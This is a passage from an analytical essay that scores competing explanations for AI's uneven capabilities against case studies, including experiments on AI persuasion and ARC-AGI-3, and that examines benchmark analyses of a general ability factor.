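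The result counts against the tacit-knowledge explanation. Volume, which takes no tacit skill, may help explain why AI won, since the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. But even the restricted AI tied with coached champions, so it did not lack whatever unwritten skill they had. In the donation experiment, participants also rated AI as more empathetic than professional canvassers, although they may have done so partly because it had convinced them.

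Verifiability also implied that AI would lag. Calling the survey a check doesn't resolve this, because the study used general models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers gave them written instructions instead of training them on survey results. If anything, the skill appeared without a check. Commercial effort also needs an added assumption to fit the result, for instance that companies paid for models that explain clearly and those models turned out to be persuasive too.

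Data abundance and task horizon fit the result without adjustment. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) had described a system the previous November that drew on a huge collection of debate evidence, so a rater could have marked persuasion as rich in data before the experiments. However, none of the five explanations concerns typing speed, which turned a tie into a win.

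This is the best designed of the three cases, and the narrowest. The participants were paid strangers, and all conversations were in writing. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed them again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, AI raised over three times as much as the canvassers for Save the Children. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

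### What three cases add up to

To combine the cases, a scorer has to turn "well" and "badly" into probabilities. For example, the scorer could give an explanation 0.7 if the outcome it implied occurred, 0.3 if the opposite occurred and 0.5 if its implication was unclear, then multiply across the three cases. The combined scores depend heavily on the date chosen for ARC-AGI-3.

| Explanation | With the September ARC-AGI-3 score | With the March score |
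|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Data abundance | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Tacit knowledge | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Verifiability | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Commercial effort | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The September score favors task horizon over data abundance by 2.3 to 1, and the March score reverses those odds. Someone who started with no preference between the two explanations would end up 70% confident in task horizon using the September score, or 70% confident in data abundance using the March score. September is the better choice for a question about what AI can do now, but a rater should have chosen the month beforehand.

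Some single ratings matter as much. Rating ARC-AGI-3 as commercially valuable would more than double the September figure for the commercial effort explanation. Verifiability's figure is low because a task that is slow to practice, like OSWorld 2.0, is treated as one that AI should do well, which Karpathy's version would not predict. Task horizon also gets full credit for predicting that AI would fail at long office jobs, even though it does not explain the failures on short ones.

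Three cases are too few to overcome this, and they aren't a random sample. They are prominent results on which the explanations disagree, and a different choice could have changed the ranking. Translation into Fijian or Quechua, for example, would favor data abundance. A fair test would need something like the 20 blind-rated tasks suggested for testing verifiability.

### One general factor

The three cases treat each task separately, but AI models tend to improve at many tasks together. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. Researchers have looked for such correlations in AI models by treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test.

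Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, applies principal component analysis to scores on the 39 benchmarks in the institute's general index. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. That sum accounts for about half of the variation. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, including graduate-level science questions, programming and games, so a model that does better on one tends to do better on all.

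A second sum was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second sum were good at carrying out tasks as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. The top five were all Anthropic models, hence its name in the analysis, "Claudiness".

A later analysis by Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. Squaring these correlations gives a rough measure of shared variation, which is 62% within a field and 46% across fields, a difference of about 16 percentage points.

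The correlations probably overstate how general the ability is. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a set that runs from 2019 to 2025 will show high correlations whatever the tests measure. Many models also lack scores on many benchmarks. The principal component analysis filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have strengthened the common factor. Studies also differ on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two from 2023, one that found three factors and another that found one.

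Even a perfect general factor would explain almost none of the unevenness in AI capability, because it describes which models are better, not which tasks are easier. For example, three models might score 40%, 60% and 80% in mathematics and 10%, 20% and 30% on photo puzzles, so that the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. If people average 30% in mathematics and 90% on the puzzles, all three models are above the human average on the first test and far below it on the second. Verifiability, data abundance, tacit knowledge and task horizon are all attempts to explain that difference between tests, which the general factor does not address.

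Commercial effort is the exception because it also concerns differences between companies. Claudiness is mild evidence for it, since the pattern matches Anthropic's known emphasis on programming agents. The analysis uses Claudiness to weigh two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives every score, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because companies work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but forecasts would differ. In a contingent world, progress on a neglected task should wait until somebody pays for it.

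Epoch AI suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models have not seen in training follow general capability. ARC-AGI-3 comes close, and Astra, which leads on it, also ranks first on the photo questions of Humanity's Sixth Sense. That fits the deep world, but we can't rule out from one model's results that OpenAI prepared for the games. A better test would use new games that their makers keep secret until the day of the trial. Someone who believes in the deep world could predict a rank correlation of at least 0.7 between the models' scores on those games and their general index. The trial should include only models from the previous six months, to limit the effect of release dates.
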